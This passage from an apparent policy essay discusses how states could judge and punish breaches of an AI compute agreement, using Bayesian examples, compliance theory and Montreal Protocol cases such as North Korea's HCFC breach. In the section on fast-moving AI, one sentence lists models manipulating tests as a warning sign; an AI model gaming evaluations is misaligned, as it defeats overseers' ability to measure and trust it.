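After the inspection, other states can watch whom the government punishes. Dismissing a technician is weak evidence that the government wasn't complicit, since a complicit government would lose almost nothing by it and may be glad of a scapegoat. Removing a provincial leader or closing a favoured company is more convincing because the government loses something it values.

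Repeated breaches are harder to interpret, since a weak government is likely to stay weak for years. A repeat breach counts more heavily against a government if it occurs through a gap that the government had promised to close and had the means to close.

### How far one sign should change a judgement

Other states can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a piece of evidence should change their opinion. The numbers here are only illustrative. Before asking for access, the other states put the chance that the central government is complicit at 20 per cent. They expect a complicit government to grant prompt access 20 per cent of the time, and a weak but sincere one 70 per cent of the time. If the government grants access,

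chance of complicity = (0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.04 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 7%.

If it refuses,

chance of complicity = (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.16 ÷ 0.40 = 40%.

Even after a refusal, the government is more likely to be weak than complicit, because a sincere government was four times as likely as a complicit one to begin with, and 30 per cent of sincere governments fail to get inspectors in promptly.

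Whether a 40 per cent chance of complicity justifies punishment depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If leaving a complicit government unpunished does three times as much harm as punishing a sincere one, punishment is worthwhile once the chance of complicity exceeds 25 per cent. The decision also depends on the starting estimate, since a rival that began at 60 per cent would lower that only to 30 per cent after prompt access and would still want to punish. Two states can therefore disagree in good faith about the same inspection, which is a reason to leave the judgement to a panel with neutral members.

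A complicit government can also learn what inspectors look for. It could then move the forbidden work elsewhere, clean up the site and let the inspectors in. The table shows how well the test works as complicit governments grant access more often, with the other numbers unchanged.

| How often a complicit government grants access | Chance of complicity after access | Chance of complicity after refusal |
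|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7% | 40% |
| 50% | 15% | 29% |
| 70% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 24% | 8% |

At 70 per cent, weak and complicit governments behave alike, so the test cannot distinguish them. At 90 per cent, a refusal counts in a government's favour because it suggests that the centre could not make its province grant access.

A test stays useful only if passing it is harder for a complicit government than for a sincere one. Same-day entry to a site the inspectors choose is harder to stage than a tour arranged two weeks ahead. Observers should also be careful about treating signs of sincerity as independent evidence, because a government that stages access will probably arrest somebody as well.

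### Help or punishment

Chayes and Chayes doubt that most treaty breaches are deliberate. They blame ambiguous language, governments' limited capacity, and the time it takes to change an economy. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur dioxide it must change what power companies and drivers do. Four years after the signing of the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of CFCs. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Rich states also have limited capacity, and Iraq's secret nuclear programme was able to draw on suppliers in the United States and West Germany.

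Chayes and Chayes treat these explanations as defences that a state acting in good faith may plead. They consider sanctions costly and hard to organize, and doubt that they work. They would also accept a level of compliance that protects a treaty's purpose, even if some parties fall short. They acknowledge that they are assuming states generally mean to comply, since nobody can measure compliance across all treaties.

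Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that good compliance may only mean that states sign easy treaties. They imagine a school board member who counts mistakes at school concerts and finds that orchestras that have lost most of their rehearsals make no more than the others. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but those orchestras may have switched to easier music.

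Downs and colleagues measure how demanding a treaty is by its *depth of cooperation*, or how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries that would otherwise charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent agree to reduce them. Both benefit, but each would do better by cheating while the other complied, and this temptation grows faster than the benefit as the reductions get larger. The victim can respond by abandoning the treaty for a while. Two periods of this punishment are enough to sustain a 5 per cent reduction, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37 per cent.

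By this reasoning, states might comply with a duty to announce large training runs even with little enforcement, because announcing a run is a small burden for a lab. A cap that stops a leading lab from training its next model would need heavy penalties.

Some evidence supports each side. The 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution counts against Chayes and Chayes's view, because its language was clear, governments had enough time, and those with more political capacity complied no better. In the EU, member states break rules both because adjusting is costly and because their legislatures and administrations cannot keep up.

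The tariff example also leaves out decentralization. A central government normally sets its own tariffs, but it may have little control over a county's data centres. Punishing the government will change what happens at those data centres only if it could have done more.

### When weakness becomes an excuse

A central government partly chooses how much control it has. If other states excuse every breach by a weak government, they create a *moral hazard*, a situation in which someone takes less care because others bear the consequences.

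Suppose a national inspectorate would cost $30 million a year and reduce the yearly chance of a serious local breach from 50 to 10 per cent. If the government pays a $100 million penalty for each breach, the inspectorate saves it an average of $40 million a year (0.4 × $100 million), which is more than the inspectorate costs. If other states halve the penalty out of sympathy for a weak government, the saving falls to $20 million, and the government saves money by staying weak.

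Similarly, a government that is held responsible only for breaches it knew about has a reason not to install monitors. A treaty could instead hold governments responsible for breaches a competent regulator would have known about. It could also make monitoring a duty in itself, so that a government without an inspectorate would be in breach even if its data centres complied.

Heavy penalties may lead a government to hide a breach it discovers at home. Lower penalties for breaches that a government reports before others find them would reduce that temptation.

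Aid can also create a moral hazard if only offenders receive it. The Montreal Protocol's fund avoids much of this problem by supporting developing countries in general. It has approved $174.5 million for plans to reduce HFCs in 91 countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

### How the Montreal Protocol handles a breach

The Montreal Protocol combines help with pressure. The Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998) and its *Indicative list of measures* provide for the following steps:

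1. A case begins when another country sends the treaty's secretariat a written complaint with supporting information, when the secretariat notices a possible breach, or when a country reports that it cannot comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts".
2. The secretariat forwards a complaint to the accused country within two weeks. The country normally has three months to reply, and the case must reach the Implementation Committee within six months of the complaint.
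3. The committee, made up of ten elected countries, looks into the facts and causes and seeks an "amicable solution". It can gather information inside the country only by invitation. Countries involved in the case may not help to draft the recommendation.
4. The meeting of all the parties decides what to do. It can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including trade.

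In practice, the committee also asks an offender for a plan with dates for returning to compliance. It can do all this without deciding whether the government was weak or complicit. In 2024 Israel consumed 4.33 tonnes of HCFCs, weighted by the damage they do to ozone, against a limit of 1.60. The breach resulted from the government's own decision to lift import limits for defence and medical uses during the war, not from local disobedience. But Israel reported and explained the breach, and its consumption fell to 0.47 tonnes in 2025.

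The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026) describes other cases that ended without a penalty. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines exceeded its limit for HFCs and offered to comply by 2035. The parties rejected such a long delay, and the country returned with a plan to comply by 2027. Zambia had counted some refrigerant mixtures twice, and its corrected figures were within the limit, so an automatic penalty would have punished it for a reporting error.

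North Korea was the first country to lose rights under the procedure. The treaty's fund had approved $22.9 million to help it comply, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/15*. After breaching its HCFC limits in 2019, it promised to end production by 2023, but reported producing 24.77 weighted tonnes that year. The parties cautioned it in three decisions, and the committee repeatedly asked for an explanation. In November 2025, the parties suspended their HCFC trade with North Korea until it complies, under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12*.

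In North Korea's case, weakness is hard to separate from defiance. The country told the secretariat it could not comply without aid, which UN Security Council sanctions had stopped. Yet it had left several requests for an explanation unanswered and had not asked for the non-financial help the UN could still give. In July 2026 the committee responded by seeking a reliable line of communication, a summary of how the sanctions would affect a new plan, and possibly an online workshop.

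The trade ban may have little effect. Under the treaty, consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so North Korea's own figures for 2023 imply net imports of about 33 tonnes. But no party had reported exporting HCFCs to it after 2021. Either some of the figures are wrong or other governments do not know what their traders are selling, and the ban relies on those governments to enforce it.

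Almost all parties have met their first HFC targets, but by Downs and colleagues' argument, how much that shows depends on how demanding the targets were. The procedure has dealt mainly with breaches revealed by countries' own data. The far larger HFC-23 discrepancy has not gone through the procedure, although any party could submit air measurements as supporting information.

The Paris climate agreement's compliance committee cannot threaten comparable penalties. By July 2026, 45 countries had not submitted climate plans due in February 2025, and twelve had ignored the committee's repeated enquiries, according to Changemakr Asia's *Quarter of countries still missing UN climate plans 18 months after deadline* (2026). North Korea also ignored requests from a committee that could recommend penalties, so penalties might not have produced the missing plans.

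The membership of such a committee can cause problems. A dispute over who should represent Eastern Europe held up the November 2025 meeting of the Montreal Protocol's parties, IISD reported, and the parties settled it only in July 2026. Countries in a dispute also may not help to draft the recommendation, so in an agreement between only the United States and China, nobody could draft it unless they brought in members from other countries.

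### Responses for an AI agreement

An AI agreement could hold central governments responsible for any breach at a large data centre, regardless of fault, and require only due diligence for small ones. A government can realistically find and control a few large sites. Other states would then not have to prove complicity in the breaches that matter most. Operators might respond by splitting a large training run across many small sites, so the agreement should apply the large-site rule to such runs too.

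Deadlines would make weak governments act and give complicit ones less time to hide evidence. A schedule might look like this:

| Time after notice | Large site | Small site |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | The government stops the run and secures the logs | The same |
| 3 days | Foreign inspectors enter | The national regulator enters |
| 30 days | The government pays a fixed penalty, whatever the cause | The government explains the cause and offers a plan with dates |
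| 90 days | Other parties suspend chip sales if the government has not fully corrected the breach | Penalties begin if the government has missed its own dates |

Graduated penalties let a sincere government return to compliance after a light penalty. But the final penalty must outweigh the benefit of the breach, which is hard to estimate for a model that might give a lab a long lead. Suspending chip sales would work better against a country that imports its chips than against the United States, whose companies design many of them. China could respond to an American breach by exceeding its own cap, but that would increase the danger the cap was meant to reduce.

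The US–China incident channel could help a sincere government report a breach before its rival finds it. A message on the first day, naming the site and inviting inspectors, would count for more than the same message sent after a newspaper had published the story. The channel would need people at both ends who understand the technology and have the authority to act. Asia Society argues that neither government has an institution with both. The US centre with the most expertise in testing models cannot control their release, and China has no clearly empowered evaluator of the most serious AI risks. An earlier US–China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue under the next US administration. A slow or confused reply from either side in a crisis could therefore result from poor organization, so it would be weak evidence of complicity.

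### If AI moves too fast for correction

The Montreal Protocol normally gives an accused country three months to reply to a complaint. In that time, a data centre with 100,000 modern chips could complete three training runs at California's threshold. North Korea lost its trading rights six years after the breach that began its case. Late action against an ozone-destroying gas still prevents further emissions. But anyone with access to a finished AI model can copy it, and inspectors could not prove that every copy was gone.

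Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, therefore proposes that governments agree in advance on when to slow or stop specified kinds of AI development. They would act if warning signs showed that dangerous abilities were approaching faster than safeguards could keep up. These signs could include a rapid rise in how much AI research AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests, or unusual growth in computing power. Wagman, who formerly chaired a risk group at the FATF, does not expect perfect verification, but aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying is the better choice.

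Such a brake would work faster if governments could require a three-day halt to a run without first deciding whether the central government was complicit. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, three idle days would cost a site with 100,000 chips about $14 million. The state that raised the alarm could repay this if inspectors found nothing, which would also discourage false alarms meant to slow a competitor.

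Halting a training run works only if someone notices the run in time, so for the largest runs governments would have to rely on checks before training begins, such as advance notice and expiring chip licences. Slower correction is adequate for a late report or a few unregistered chips.
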